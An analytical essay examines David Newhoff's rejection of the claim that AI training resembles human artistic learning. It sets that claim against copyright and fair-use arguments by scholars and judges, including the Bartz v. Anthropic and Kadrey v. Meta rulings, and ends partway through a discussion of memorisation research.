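# David Newhoff's rejection of the claim that AI models learn like human artists

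## David Newhoff and the comparison he rejects

David Newhoff is an American writer and advocate for artists' rights. From December 2011 to December 2025 he ran The Illusion of More, a personal blog about copyright and the politics of the internet. There he criticized the claim, made by AI companies and some law professors, that training an AI model on creative works is relevantly like a person learning from them. They make this comparison to defend using other people's books and pictures to build systems that generate text, images and music. If a novelist owes nothing for reading novels before writing one, they argue, a developer owes nothing for training a model on them. Newhoff rejects the comparison in a short post, *AIs Don’t Learn Jack Shit About Art*, arguing that artists make art out of human experience and a model has none.

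Before turning to copyright, Newhoff worked in film for more than twenty years, mostly in New York, as an editor, director, writer and producer. In an interview for the Warfare of Art & Law Podcast, *Copyright Advocate & Author David Newhoff on State Sovereign Immunity*, he dated the change to around 2011, when Congress was considering SOPA and PIPA, two bills against foreign piracy websites. He was a friend of the head of the Copyright Alliance, an advocacy group for copyright owners, and did some work for it. He supported the bills, and later wrote on The Illusion of More that he had thought the online campaign against them a mixture of "hysteria, ignorance, lazy journalism, and corporate manipulation". His book *Who Invented Oscar Wilde?* (2020) follows a nineteenth-century Supreme Court case about whether a photograph can have an author. He also co-founded RightsClick with the copyright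 lawyer Steven Tepp. Its software helps independent artists register their works and take first steps against infringers. PetaPixel's *RightsClick Wants to Simplify the Process of Protecting Copyrights* (2022) covered its launch.

Newhoff is not a lawyer, as he acknowledges. When the US Copyright Office asked the public more than thirty questions about AI, he answered over a dozen. He told the podcast he was "just arrogant enough" to think he had something to offer. He is also not a neutral party, though that does not settle whether he is right. He is now Vice President of Research and Strategy at the Association of American Publishers, the main trade body of US book publishers, according to its *Our Team* page. Albanese (2026) reports in *U.S. Department of Justice Files Legal Brief* that book publishers have sued both Google and Meta over AI training. Newhoff had stopped writing the blog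 by the time he announced its closure in February 2026, and a notice on it asks readers not to attribute the posts to his employers.

### The law in outline

In the United States, copyright attaches to an original work as soon as somebody writes it down or records it, and it lasts for the author's life plus seventy years. Almost any text longer than a sentence qualifies, as the law professors Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey (2021) observe in *Fair Learning*, so nearly everything a developer might want to train on is under copyright unless it is very old. The owner's most basic right is the reproduction right, which is the exclusive right to make copies under section 106(1) of the Copyright Act. Reading a printed book makes no copy, so it requires no permission.

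Copyright covers the particular expression in a work, but not its ideas or facts, or an artist's general style. Newhoff illustrates this with Lynn Goldsmith's photographic portrait of the musician Prince. Nobody owns Prince's face, and anyone could photograph it, but Goldsmith owned her particular expression in the portrait. The same rule limits what artists can claim over an AI system's output. A group of artists suing the makers of image generators argued that everything the generators produced was a derivative work of everything in the training data. Newhoff supports the artists' cause but called that "not a very sound claim", since a derivative work has to contain some of the original's protected expression.

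Copying protected expression without a licence can still be lawful if it counts as fair use, a defence that judges decide case by case on four factors:

- the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial;
- the nature of the work, which Newhoff, in The Illusion of More's *Reversal in Thomson Reuters Case May Bode Well For Copyright Owners*, glosses as whether it is more factual or more creative;
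- how much of the work the user took;
- the effect on the market for the work, or on its value.

Most of the argument about AI concerns the purpose of the use and its effect on the market. To assess purpose, judges ask whether the use is transformative, meaning that it has a further purpose or a different character from the original's. In 2023 the Supreme Court tightened that test in a case over a portrait of Prince that Andy Warhol had based on Goldsmith's photograph. Newhoff welcomed the decision because he thought defendants had stretched "transformative" to cover almost anything a little different from its source. Yet he told the Copyright Office that the case had little bearing on whether AI training is inherently fair use. But his old associates at the Copyright Alliance (2026) argue in a brief against OpenAI that the Warhol decision significantly undermines the fair use rulings on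 which the company relies.

The human authorship requirement is a separate rule that copyright protects only what a human created. Newhoff's book approaches it through the photographer Napoleon Sarony, whose portrait of Oscar Wilde a printing company had copied. The company's lawyers argued that a photograph had no author. The Supreme Court upheld the copyright because Sarony had posed his sitter and controlled the details of the picture. Newhoff sees the same difficulty returning with AI, where the Copyright Office must decide how much control over a machine makes its user an author. The requirement determines who, if anyone, can own what a model produces, but it does not by itself determine what a developer may copy to build the model.

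### What training does

Training starts with copying. Developers gather works from the internet and elsewhere and generally keep them on their own machines, as the law professor Matthew Sag explains in *Fairness and Fair Use in Generative AI* (2024). They store the copies so they can delete duplicates, filter out toxic material, test the finished model and perhaps train it again. The makers of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, used about 2.3 billion captioned pictures.

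Software then turns each work into numbers. It cuts text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and represents a picture as a grid of pixel values. The model is a formula with adjustable numbers called weights, often many billions of them. Given a run of tokens from a book, a language model computes a probability for every token that might come next. The training program then looks up the token that actually follows and usually measures the error as −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave that token. The error is about 4.6 if *p* is 1 per cent and about 0.7 if *p* is 50 per cent.

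The program next works out, for each weight, how the error would change if that weight rose slightly. It calls this rate of change the slope and moves the weight a small step the other way:

new weight = old weight − (step size × slope)

Then it repeats the procedure many times on more text. Many image generators are trained on the same principle with a different task. The program adds random noise to a picture, the model estimates the noise, and the error is the difference between the estimate and the actual noise.

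After training, the developer has a file of weights and can run the model without the original dataset. It is a question of fact whether the weights retain some of the works closely enough to reproduce them, which is called memorisation.

The mechanical description of training shows that it is a kind of statistical fitting, but leaves open whether a person's learning is, in part, something similar. Critics of the comparison often stop at this description. Roanie Levy, an adviser to a company that licenses copyrighted works, writes in Copyright Clearance Center's *Anthropomorphizing AI* that a model which "learns" merely adjusts its weights, with no comprehension and no spark of creativity. But a physiologist could describe a student's reading as changes in the strength of connections between brain cells, and that account would leave out comprehension too.

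### The case for the comparison

OpenAI and Microsoft now make this comparison in court. In the consolidated copyright suits against OpenAI in New York, they argue that their models "learn" from works rather than reproduce them, according to Hendrix (2026), in *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*. The US Justice Department sided with the companies in September 2026. Its lawyers described training as copying works to feed them into a model "as learning material", as quoted in Sterne Kessler's *The DOJ Chimes In on Fair Use and AI*. As of November 2026, the judge had not yet ruled.

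Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired* magazine, gave a fuller popular version of the comparison in *Training AIs to Make Art*, on his blog The Technium. A professional artist, he writes, sees hundreds of thousands of images over a lifetime. The favourites shape the artist's early work, often unconsciously, and even mature work almost always resembles something that came before. Image generators, in Kelly's words, "do the same". From millions of pictures they pick up the curves and colours that Picasso favoured and the boiler and wheels that make a steam locomotive recognisable, so they can produce a locomotive in Picasso's style. Kelly goes further and writes that the system imagines the picture "in the way a human artist would imagine a scene". He offers no support for that claim, but the rest of his case doesn't depend on it. It rests on the more modest observation that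 both painter and machine take in many old images and produce a new one.

Even in its modest form, the comparison is awkward for the objector. A painter who studies Andrew Wyeth's pictures for ten years and then sells landscapes that look rather like them owes Wyeth nothing. Few painters would want to change this, because most of them learned in a similar way. Anyone who thinks an AI developer should pay has to name a difference between the two cases that would not also require the painter to pay.

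Lemley and Casey turned the comparison into a legal argument in 2021, before chatbots and image generators were widely used. Older software for analysing text followed rules that engineers had written. Lemley and Casey argue that a machine learning system approaches a task "in much the same way humans do: by trying to learn". It learns to distinguish a cat from a dog by guessing at examples and improving with its mistakes, without being told how. They admit that machines learn far more slowly than humans and may need millions or even billions of examples.

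Lemley and Casey's legal argument concerns what the learner wants from the work. A developer of self-driving cars copies a photograph of a stop sign so that the system can recognise stop signs, not for the photographer's lighting or composition. People do the same when they copy a text only for its ideas. Because copyright doesn't protect ideas, Lemley and Casey argue that judges weighing fair use should ask whether the copier wanted the expression or only the unprotected material in the work. They add that the works in a training set may have millions of owners, so requiring a licence for every work would in effect forbid the use and pay nobody.

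The stop sign is a good example for Lemley and Casey because the photographer's art is irrelevant to the task. A developer who trains a model to write fiction is less clearly indifferent to how novelists write. Lemley and Casey concede that if somebody trains a system to make a song in the style of Ariana Grande, the fair use question "can—and should—become much tougher". Their argument is therefore strongest for systems that recognise things, and it weakens as a system comes closer to doing the work that Newhoff's artists do for a living.

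Sag reaches a similar result while hardly needing the comparison. His theory concerns non-expressive use, which is copying that never delivers the author's original expression to a new audience. In Sag (2026), *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag*, submitted to the New York court in support of neither side, he cites two decades of decisions about machines that copy in order to analyse. One concerned a plagiarism detector that stored students' essays. Others concerned Google and a university library consortium, which had scanned millions of books to make them searchable. In each case the copies were complete but did not give the public a substitute for the originals, and the judges found fair use. Sag argues that training belongs in this line of cases unless significant market harm outweighs it. In 2025 two federal judges ruled for AI developers on broadly these grounds, in *Bartz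 v. Anthropic* and *Kadrey v. Meta*.

Sag's argument would hold even if models and people were proved to learn in entirely different ways, since nobody supposes that a plagiarism detector learns to write as a student does. The argument is open to challenge because a generative model, unlike a search index, can produce new works for people to read. Sag accepts that this difference matters. He would judge whether training is transformative by what the model produces under realistic conditions, and he allows that how a developer obtained the works may also count.

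Bracha (2024), in *The Work of Copyright in the Age of Machine Production*, goes further than Sag. He says both camps assume that copying for training infringes unless fair use excuses it, and he thinks both are wrong. He calls their error the "physicalist fallacy", which is to treat the existence of a physical copy as what copyright law is about. On his account, the law gives authors control over expression as something people read, watch or hear. A copy that nobody will ever consume in that way is "an irrelevant physical fact", so the copying falls outside copyright before any question of fair use comes up.

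The idea is elegant and would make training legally similar to reading, since neither would involve the author's rights. But it fits poorly with the statute, which grants an exclusive right to reproduce the work without requiring that anyone enjoy the reproduction. The other scholars on this side do not accept it. Sag writes that storing training copies "no doubt triggers the reproduction right", and Lemley and Casey write that "intermediate copying is still copying". All three rely on fair use instead.

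### Three claims in one

Newhoff complains in his post that the comparison fosters "a legal, moral, and cultural equivalency". He is right that people use it to argue for several things at once. Its defenders may mean that training resembles human learning as a process, that the law should treat the two alike, or that artists have no moral grounds to complain, and any of these claims could be true without the others.

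The claim about process is partly empirical. Levy cites an experiment by Berglund and colleagues in which a model that had learned a fact in one direction often failed to give it in the other. It might say who Valentina Tereshkova was but fail to name the first woman in space. People seldom fail in that way, so the finding counts against a close likeness. But the experiment tested particular models, and a weakness in one generation of models gives little support to a conclusion about what all models must be.

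Even if AI models learn like human artists, the legal claim does not follow, and Sag's version of it does not depend on the likeness. A rule that treated machines exactly like people might not even help developers, because they would still have to justify their copies. In *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco*, which Lemley and Casey discuss, an oil company's scientists photocopied journal articles for the ideas in them. The appeals court ruled against the company, even though the scientists were people copying in order to learn.

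The comparison's more careful defenders do not make the moral claim. Bracha takes the threat to authors' livelihoods seriously and argues only that copyright is the wrong way to deal with it. Kelly writes that the machines do what artists do, but he also asks whether artists should have a say in what happens to their influence, a share of its value, or a way to withdraw their pictures from the training set. He knows of no artist who ever hid work from human students for fear of imitation, but he expects that some will now want to hide it from machines.

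## Newhoff's argument that artists learn from experience

Newhoff wrote *AIs Don’t Learn Jack Shit About Art* partly to correct an ally, Peter Csathy, an intellectual property lawyer who writes about the media business. The post, on The Illusion of More, is undated, but its subject places it between 2022, when image generators and ChatGPT reached the public, and December 2025, when the blog ended. It begins by quoting Csathy, who took the artists' side but doubted that they would win. In August 2023, in Fearless Media's *Recent Court Action Does Not Bode Well For Artist Claims*, he predicted that a federal judge in California would treat the training of image generators as fair use. The article that Newhoff quotes is similarly pessimistic, and it ends by answering people who say that humans "train" on copyrighted works all the time. Csathy writes that humans "typically aren't plagiarizing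 or making actual copies", whereas generative AI copies every word it scrapes.

Newhoff agrees, but he thinks Csathy concedes too much, because pointing out a difference between the two kinds of training accepts that they are comparable. Newhoff calls the comparison "dumb", or at least useless, and wants it dismissed outright because it gives machines the legal, moral and cultural standing of artists.

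People also copy when they learn, which is a good reason to want more than Csathy's reply, though Newhoff does not give it. The law professor Jane Ginsburg, quoted in Copyright Alliance's *Comparing AI Training to Human Learning Is Cartoonishly Absurd*, also rejects the comparison because machines make copies. Yet she grants that an art student might sketch Velázquez's *Las Meninas* for private study, and that nobody would call the student an infringer. She objects to machines copying "on a massive scale". A difference of scale leaves room to dispute where the line falls, and a difference based on copying would shrink if developers found a way to train without keeping copies. Newhoff is looking for a difference in kind, but unlike Csathy and Ginsburg, he does not base his argument on something copyright law regulates.

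### The shell, the canvas and the prayer

Newhoff's first example is a child who finds a pretty shell on a beach and puts it on her nightstand. She holds it, studies it and perhaps makes discoveries about it. He says the shell has many of the qualities of art but is not art, because no human made it. He says the same of whatever an AI system generates autonomously.

He then says that an original Van Gogh is valuable partly because there is only one, but also because people sense that something of the painter remains in it, as they do with an autograph. Finally, he writes that art without its undefinable ingredient is "as empty as a prayer without faith". Newhoff is an atheist, and with a little practice he could perform a religious rite correctly. An observer might notice nothing wrong, but the act would be meaningless.

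The prayer is the most useful of the three examples because it can be performed flawlessly. On Newhoff's view, a generated picture that he can't tell from a painter's is only a better performance of the rite, so improvements in AI models don't address his argument. People often care about origins in this way. A letter of condolence loses most of its value when the recipient learns that the writer sent the same one to forty people, although the words haven't changed.

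But the shell and the prayer imply different tests for art. The shell fails because no human made it, while the atheist's rite, which a human does perform, fails because he has no faith. Greeting cards drawn by a bored illustrator would pass the first test and arguably fail the second. Newhoff would presumably count them as art, since he says that art can be bad, decorative or commercial. He could add that even a bored illustrator draws on life experience. But if every human does this without trying, requiring it adds little to the requirement that a human made the work.

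Newhoff mostly assumes that art must be human-made, calling it so "by definition" and the human contribution "axiomatic". The shell illustrates this definition for readers who already accept it, but some people don't. Stephen Thaler, who tried to copyright a picture his own AI program generated, said in a column carried by ArcaMax that creativity is "not limited to human products". The media theorist Lev Manovich, in *A Medium That Thinks*, complains that debates about AI treat "art" and "creativity" as timeless categories, when they are fairly recent inventions of the Romantic period. Newhoff's idea that a painter's spirit lingers in the canvas sounds like a Romantic view of art.

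The border between shells and sculpture is also less firm than Newhoff suggests. For centuries Chinese collectors have mounted naturally eroded rocks on carved stands and prized them much as they prized paintings. Newhoff describes a similar case in The Illusion of More's *The Courts Should Embrace the Novelty of Generative AI in Copyright Law*, where he compares generative AI to the sea wearing stone into a "natural sculpture". His best answer to the rocks is probably that the collector's selection and the carved stand are human contributions, and that without them the rock would not be sculpture.

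Unlike a shell, a generated picture draws on other people's pictures, as artists' advocates usually stress. Charlesworth (2025), for example, argues that AI systems store the works fed to them and that their output is a function of the copied material. The more a generated picture owes to human artists, the less it resembles a shell. I think Newhoff can still hold both that the picture is like a shell and that it draws on human work. If a photocopier jams and prints two poems on top of each other, the sheet is full of human expression, but nobody has expressed anything by combining them.

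Newhoff limits his claim to what AI systems generate "autonomously", and he accepts AI as a tool. In The Illusion of More's *USCO Issues 2nd Report on Artificial Intelligence*, he welcomed the Copyright Office's view that authors can use AI to correct colours or check grammar without losing protection. In The Illusion of More's *Music Making Gen AI*, he allowed that an AI product has a much stronger claim to promote authorship when a creator uses it to realise "her own mental conception". He is less impressed by users who type a prompt and accept the output. The Copyright Office calls this "authorship by adoption", and Newhoff likens it to claiming copyright in a work one has found.

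### The argument from experience

Near the end of the post Newhoff offers readers a way to agree with him without accepting any of this. Perhaps it is enough, he writes, to understand that artists do not merely learn by studying the mechanics of earlier art. Such study is often part of an artist's education but not necessarily the most important part, and many artists have no formal training. What the artist fundamentally does is "synthesize experience into expressive works" that comment on human experience and alter it. His argument can be set out like this:

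1. Artists make art by turning experience into works that comment on human experience and alter it.
2. Learning to make art therefore takes human experience, as well as whatever an artist picks up from earlier works.
3. An AI model cannot have human experience.
4. So a model cannot learn to make art as artists do.

Critics made similar arguments years before ChatGPT appeared. When technologists produced the "Next Rembrandt", a computer-generated portrait in the painter's style, the critic Jonathan Jones replied that understanding Rembrandt required the experience of "plague, poverty, old age". Arrowsmith Press' *Rembrandt Redux* quotes his response at length.

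The third premise is nearly true by definition, since Newhoff specifies *human* experience. The second is easier to attack, because artists often depict experiences they have never had. Stephen Crane wrote *The Red Badge of Courage*, a novel about a soldier in the American Civil War, without having seen a battle. He relied on other people's accounts, and a language model's training data contains many such accounts. Newhoff's best reply is that Crane had been afraid of other things and could use that fear to imagine a soldier's, while a model has only the accounts.

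Even if Newhoff's argument works, it doesn't show that training is not learning. He says he could learn to perform the rite correctly, so by his own account a person can learn the outward part of a practice without the inward part. A model might in the same way learn perspective, or how to hide the murderer's identity until the last chapter of a detective novel. The post's title therefore claims more than his argument shows. The argument does count against the claim he sets out to reject, that AIs learn from artistic works "the same way human artists learn", and against Kevin Kelly's suggestion that an image generator imagines a scene as an artist would.

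Newhoff's argument from experience is much weaker against Kelly's modest version of the claim, that both painters and machines make new pictures out of old ones. Newhoff grants that artists often study earlier work. Defenders of AI training base their comparison on that part of an artist's education, because a painter who has studied another painter's pictures owes nothing for the influence. The painter also has experiences such as falling in love and burying her parents, but it isn't obvious why these should make the influence free for her and not for a developer.

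One possible answer is that artists add something from their own lives to what they take from earlier art, and later artists can use it in turn, while a model only recombines what it took. Newhoff doesn't argue this in the post, and developers would dispute that models only recombine. But he needs an argument like this to show why artists' experience is a reason to treat the painter and the developer differently.

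### Whether experience matters to copyright

Copyright law does not require readers to bring life experience to a book. Someone with little life experience who reads forty romance novels only to work out the formula needs no more permission than a poet does. A model's lack of experience therefore can't by itself make training unlawful. Matthew Sag, for example, said in testimony to the US Senate that GPT models have no thoughts or feelings to express (Sag, 2023), but he still thinks that training is generally fair use.

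The argument from experience also applies whatever the model was trained on. A model trained entirely on licensed books, or on paintings from before 1800, would have no more human experience than one trained on pirated copies. Cal Newport reports in *Brandon Sanderson vs. AI Art* that Sanderson, a novelist, tried to work out why AI art disgusted him. He disliked the use of existing artists' work, but decided he would still be concerned if the training had involved no copyrighted work. An objection of this sort may be a good reason to dislike AI art, but it can't explain what is wrong with training on somebody's novel without a licence.

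Newhoff's best reply is to argue only that any resemblance between AI models and art students doesn't justify the copying. He doesn't have to prove that the models' lack of experience makes it wrong. Developers offer the comparison with human learners as an excuse for copying, so if the comparison fails, they need a different excuse. Even a perfect resemblance might not be enough, as the Texaco scientists' case suggests. Brauneis (2024) points out in *Copyright and the Training of Humans and Machines* that copyright gives human learners no blanket immunity.

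Newhoff can also cite the human authorship requirement, which already makes a work's human origin matter in law. In the post, he mentions it only to say that the human contribution to art is more than a legal doctrine. He argues in other posts that training undermines the purpose of copyright, and that argument doesn't depend on what artists feel.

### What the comparison gets right, and who is learning

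The computer scientist Aaron Hertzmann sees more value than Newhoff does in comparing AI training to human learning. In *A Catalog of “AI” Art Analogies*, he examines analogies for AI art, including photography, theft and parrots, and notes how each one helps, what its users imply and where it misleads. Hertzmann thinks the comparison with human learning helps because people underestimate how much art comes from other art. Homer, Shakespeare and Van Gogh all worked within traditions, and the genius who invents everything from scratch is a myth. People who use the comparison imply that training a model on data is "a completely valid thing to do". But Hertzmann rejects the idea that an algorithm works just like a person, and adds that people have a higher moral status than machines and that there are limits on when people may copy too.

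Van Gogh was plainly both the individual presence that Newhoff describes and the heir to other painters that Hertzmann describes. Newhoff admits that artists study earlier art but passes over it quickly, and I think Hertzmann treats the subject better. One can accept everything Hertzmann says about influence and still deny that it settles what a developer may do.

The artist Eryk Salvaggio also rejects the comparison, for a different reason, in Cybernetic Forests' *The Guild of St. Luke*, an essay from about March 2024. He says he knows no artists who learned to make art by looking at art. They learned by making things, "whether it was on a canvas or Photoshop or a banjo". He argues that people who compare AI to an apprentice copying a master forget that apprentices in the European guilds also mixed paint, stretched canvas, learned to handle particular brushes and got constant feedback from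 the people around them. They also paid for access to the master. Artists drew from nature too, whereas every photograph in a model's training data records something that another person chose to look at.

Salvaggio's idea of experience is more concrete than Newhoff's and easier to check. It suits painters better than novelists, who do learn a great deal by reading. Salvaggio also overstates his case when he says that AI training lacks feedback. Training consists of repeated correction, and developers now often adjust finished models using people's ratings of their output. Still, measuring how far a model's output is from an existing picture is different from a teacher's criticism.

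Unlike Newhoff, Salvaggio doesn't deny that AI images can be art. He finds it exciting that some of them could pass for human work, and he says artists can make avant-garde work by misusing the tools. A critic can therefore reject the comparison between AI and human learning without holding any particular definition of art, which avoids most of the trouble that the shell and the prayer cause for Newhoff.

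Salvaggio's best point is that an image model, unlike a human student looking at a painting, doesn't exist until a company has collected the pictures and trained it. Artists who ask for payment are asking the company that gathered the pictures, and Salvaggio doubts that anybody there looked at them.

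## Whether a machine's copying differs in law from a person's reading

The company that gathers the works also copies them many times. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, three authors sued Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Anthropic's engineers had copied selected books from a central library into a training set, made cleaned versions without headers or page numbers, turned those into tokens, and copied the tokens repeatedly during training. Anthropic admitted that even estimating the number of copies would be impractical, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Fair Use* (2025).

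Unlike someone who reads a printed book, an AI developer makes copies that it has to defend. One argument it can make is that its model learns as humans do.

### What Newhoff says about copying

Newhoff is more cautious about copying than about art. He warned in *“Fair Use” is Not a Great Business Plan* (The Illusion of More, January 2024) that a company relying on fair use has in effect accepted that it may be liable and should expect lawsuits. But he opposed asking Congress to declare that training is never fair use, because he thought that would be unjust to any developer whose facts supported the defence.

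In another post that month, he wrote that whether training violates the reproduction right was "the nail-biting question of the moment." He thought the *New York Times* had the strongest case yet against an AI developer because it could print its articles beside near-verbatim output from ChatGPT. To him, this showed that the model reproduced the articles and that its output could replace them. He cited TVEyes, a service that let subscribers search and watch television clips. An appeals court found the service slightly transformative but ruled against it because it made so much of Fox News's material available. Two nonfiction authors, Nicholas Basbanes and Nicholas Gage, also sued OpenAI and Microsoft, but without side-by-side evidence. Newhoff thought their cause was just but that infringement would be harder for them to prove.

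His doubt is a little surprising, since even Sag, Lemley and Casey, who generally favour developers, accept that training copies fall within the reproduction right. Newhoff seems to confuse the files a developer stores with whatever the finished model retains. Near-verbatim output is good evidence of what the model retains, but a company's own records can prove that it stored the files. The plaintiffs in *Bartz* alleged no infringing output, and they still defeated Anthropic's fair use defence for its library of pirated books.

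In a 2023 episode of the Warfare of Art & Law Podcast, *Copyright Advocate & Author David Newhoff on IP, AI and Artists' Rights*, Newhoff rejected the theory that every output derives from every input. He also noted that the judge in the artists' suit over image generators had let the direct infringement claim proceed.

Newhoff is less persuasive when he answers people who deny that training infringes at all. In The Illusion of More's *AI Works Do Not “Compete” with Works of Authorship*, he discusses a report in which Anna Chauvet and Karthik Kumar argue on technical grounds that training involves no infringement, and then that it is fair use anyway. He says the second argument casts doubt on the first. But lawyers routinely argue in the alternative, and Newhoff himself remarks that omitting fair use from a court filing would probably be malpractice. An expert who makes both arguments may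 expect some readers to reject one of them.

In *The Generative AI Fair Use Defense Under Google Books*, published on The Illusion of More, Newhoff objects to applying the Google Books precedent to AI training. The court approved Google's scanning in 2015 largely because the search tool gave people information about the books, whereas training, he argues, "informs" only the machine. An image generator trained on Renaissance paintings learns to make pictures that look like them without teaching its user about them. If he is right, likening the model to a student hurts the developer's case, because copyright is supposed to spread knowledge among people.

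Newhoff admits in a footnote that this oversimplifies what AI can do. It fits chatbots especially badly, since people ask them about Renaissance painting and get useful answers. He also allows that a generator might count as transformative if human authors use it as a tool. His firmer point is that Google's search tool was finished and its purpose was clear when the court ruled, while judges in the AI cases have to assess products that are still changing quickly.

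### How two judges treated the comparison

In June 2025, two judges of the same federal court in California ruled on AI training within two days of each other, and both found it transformative. William Alsup, in *Bartz*, accepted the comparison with a human reader, but Vince Chhabria, in *Kadrey v. Meta*, rejected it.

Anthropic had downloaded over seven million pirated copies of books. It later bought millions of printed books, cut off the bindings and scanned the pages. Alsup ruled that training on the books was fair use, and so was scanning the purchased books to replace the paper copies. But he ruled that Anthropic had no right to stock a permanent library with pirated copies, some of which it kept even after deciding not to train on them. The company later agreed to settle the case for $1.5 billion.

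By Alsup's account, the authors themselves compared training a model on their books to using the books to train a person to read and write, and argued that they should therefore be able to stop it. They presumably meant that people have always learned to write from good books, so Anthropic had given theirs no new purpose. Alsup replied that authors can't exclude anyone from learning from their works. Readers may have to pay to get a text, he said, but making them pay each time they reread it, remember it or draw on it in their own writing "would be unthinkable".

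The authors also objected that Anthropic wanted the model to memorise the creative elements of their books. Alsup said this repeated their earlier argument. He reasoned that a person could read all the modern classics for their exceptional expression, memorise them and write in a blend of their styles without infringing copyright.

The Copyright Alliance objects to Alsup's example, pointing out that such a reader makes no copies, while training copies and retains complete works on a scale no learner approaches. Alsup did address the copies: he used the comparison to identify the purpose of training, then held that any copies the process reasonably required shared that purpose. In his view, the models trained "like any reader aspiring to be a writer", to produce something different rather than to replicate the books. The argument is coherent, but it depends on the company's purpose being like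 the reader's.

The authors' last argument on this point, and the closest to Newhoff's, was that computers should not be allowed to learn this way even if people may. They cited *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*, in which a company used a competitor's legal materials to train its own tool for finding court opinions. Alsup answered that the Ross tool was not generative and did the same job as the product it copied from. That distinguishes the case, but it doesn't explain why a company's software should have the same freedom as a human reader.

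Alsup's findings are also hard to reconcile with Lemley and Casey's theory, in which a developer copies expression only to reach the unprotected ideas and facts. He found that Anthropic valued books like the authors' for "the creative expressions they contained" and wanted good writing because its customers wanted Claude to write well. He could still find fair use because he thought copyright left people free to learn style and technique, however much they admired the particular sentences.

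Newhoff (2025) published a first response, headed *Not So Fast*, three days after the order. In his later post on competition, he criticised Alsup for "buying into the anthropomorphic comparison between machine learning and human education". He was responding to a passage in which Alsup likened training's effect on the book market to that of teaching schoolchildren to write.

In *Kadrey*, thirteen authors sued Meta for training its Llama models on pirated books. The comparison again came from the authors' side. Law professors supporting them argued that training a model on a book is "akin to a human reading one", so Meta had the same purpose as the book's ordinary readers. Judge Chhabria disagreed, writing that a model's "consumption of a book is different than a person's" because it takes in text to learn statistical patterns in how people use words together (reproduced in ChatGPT Is Eating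 the World, *Meta prevails on fair use in AI training in Kadrey v. Meta*, 2025).

Chhabria also considered a professor who copies a book for a student, so that the student can use the knowledge to do great things. He thought this differed from Meta's copying too. According to the law firm Perkins Coie, he stressed that Meta had built a general-purpose tool available to anyone.

These differences helped Meta. According to Mondaq's *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, Chhabria found the use transformative partly because a model doesn't process books the way a person reads them. People read the plaintiffs' books for entertainment or education, while Meta processed them to make software that could draft emails, summarise documents and write code. The less this processing resembles reading, the easier it is to show that Meta's purpose differed from a reader's.

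So refuting the comparison is not enough for an author to win the first fair use factor, and may even help the developer on it. Newhoff's claim that a model can't have human experience supports, on this factor, the view that Meta used the books for something new. Lee (2025), a law professor who testified to the US Senate the following month, agreed with the result in both cases even though the two judges disagreed about learning. He also warned that fair use depends on the facts and that some uses might not qualify.

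Newhoff avoids this difficulty by looking at what the model produces rather than how it was trained. In a July 2025 post on Illusion of More, he calls both judges' findings of transformative use "tautological". He argues that if authors write books to entertain and inform, and people use the competing AI output for the same reasons, the purposes aren't different.

This is a better argument than the one from experience, because it addresses the question a judge has to answer. It would work well against a company that trained a model on romance novels solely to produce more romance novels. It is harder to apply to a general-purpose model, since much of what people do with one has nothing to do with novels. A judge would have to decide whether to treat writing novels as the model's purpose or as one use among many.

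The two rulings settle less than their praise for the technology might suggest, and neither binds other courts. Meta won on its training claim because the authors had presented no evidence of market harm, which Chhabria thought might have won them the case. He wrote in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying the Plaintiffs’ Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2025) that training on protected works without permission would be illegal "in many circumstances". He did count the differences between teaching a person and building a machine in authors' favor, but under the fourth fair use factor.

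### Seven million books

A person who reads one book a week for sixty years finishes about 3,100 books. Anthropic's seven million pirated copies would keep more than 2,200 such readers busy for life. Some of those copies were duplicates, including five of Andrea Bartz's novel *The Herd*. But even if every title had come in five copies, there would have been 1.4 million different books, enough for about 450 reading lifetimes. Anthropic trained on only some of the books, but if it had used one per cent of those 1.4 million titles, that would still have been more than four people could read in their lifetimes.

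The scale of the copying makes the word "learning" seem strained, but it doesn't by itself make the copying unlawful. Judges decide fair use for particular works, and a novelist whose book was one of seven million had no more of her text copied than if it had been one of ten. A person who could read seven million books wouldn't need permission to do so. An argument from scale therefore has to explain why the law should treat reading on a very large scale differently.

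Copyright gives owners rights over copying and public performance but not over private reading, viewing or listening, and some people argue that training is the functional equivalent of these unregulated activities. Brauneis replies that copyright leaves them unregulated on the assumption that human memory and cognition are limited. Those limits would matter because a reader forgets most of a novel within a month and needs a year or more to write one, so unregulated reading does authors little harm. Generative models don't share those limits, so Brauneis argues that they shouldn't automatically get an exemption based on them.

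Brauneis also argues that computers take no pleasure in the works they process and can't remember or act on aesthetic reactions to them, which makes their processing fundamentally different from human experience. Newhoff makes a similar argument to say what art is, but Brauneis uses his to explain why, in law, the freedom to read shouldn't extend to training.

The statute does not mention memory, however, and someone who remembers every page she reads is as free to read as anyone. Brauneis's account is more convincing as an explanation of why the rules worked than as an interpretation of their text. It should matter most to a legislature, or to a judge who has discretion under fair use. It also defeats only the claim to an automatic exemption, so a developer could accept everything Brauneis says about machines and still rely on Chhabria's finding that a different kind of processing has a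 different purpose.

The US Copyright Office drew a similar contrast in its 2025 report on AI training, observing that people retain imperfect impressions of the works they encounter, while training involves perfect copies that a machine can analyse almost instantly. The files that go into training are perfect copies, but the finished model's weights may retain a great deal of one book and almost nothing of another.

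### What models retain

Retention matters because the Copyright Act defines a copy as a material object that fixes a work so that people can perceive or reproduce it, "either directly or with the aid of a machine or device". Someone who learns a poem by heart hasn't made a copy in this sense. But a developer keeps a model's weights on a physical drive, and if a machine can reproduce a book from them, the weights may be a copy of the book. A company that lets the public download the weights, as Meta does with Llama, could then be distributing copies.

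Alsup assumed that Anthropic's models had memorised the authors' books almost verbatim, but he did not find this as a fact. Anthropic had asked him to rule without a trial, so he had to draw factual inferences in the authors' favour. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC* (2025), an official summary of the case, likewise describes the retention of compressed copies as an allegation. The order does quote a document in the record saying that the models "memorize[d] A LOT, like A LOT", but this remark does not quantify the memorisation.

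In *Extracting Memorized Pieces of (Copyrighted) Books from Open-Weight Language Models*, Cooper and colleagues (2025), including Mark Lemley, the co-author of *Fair Learning*, measured how much text language models had memorised from books. They tested more than a dozen models with public weights on dozens of books. They divided the books into short passages and calculated how likely each model was to reproduce a passage word for word. A passage counted as memorised if the probability was above one half.

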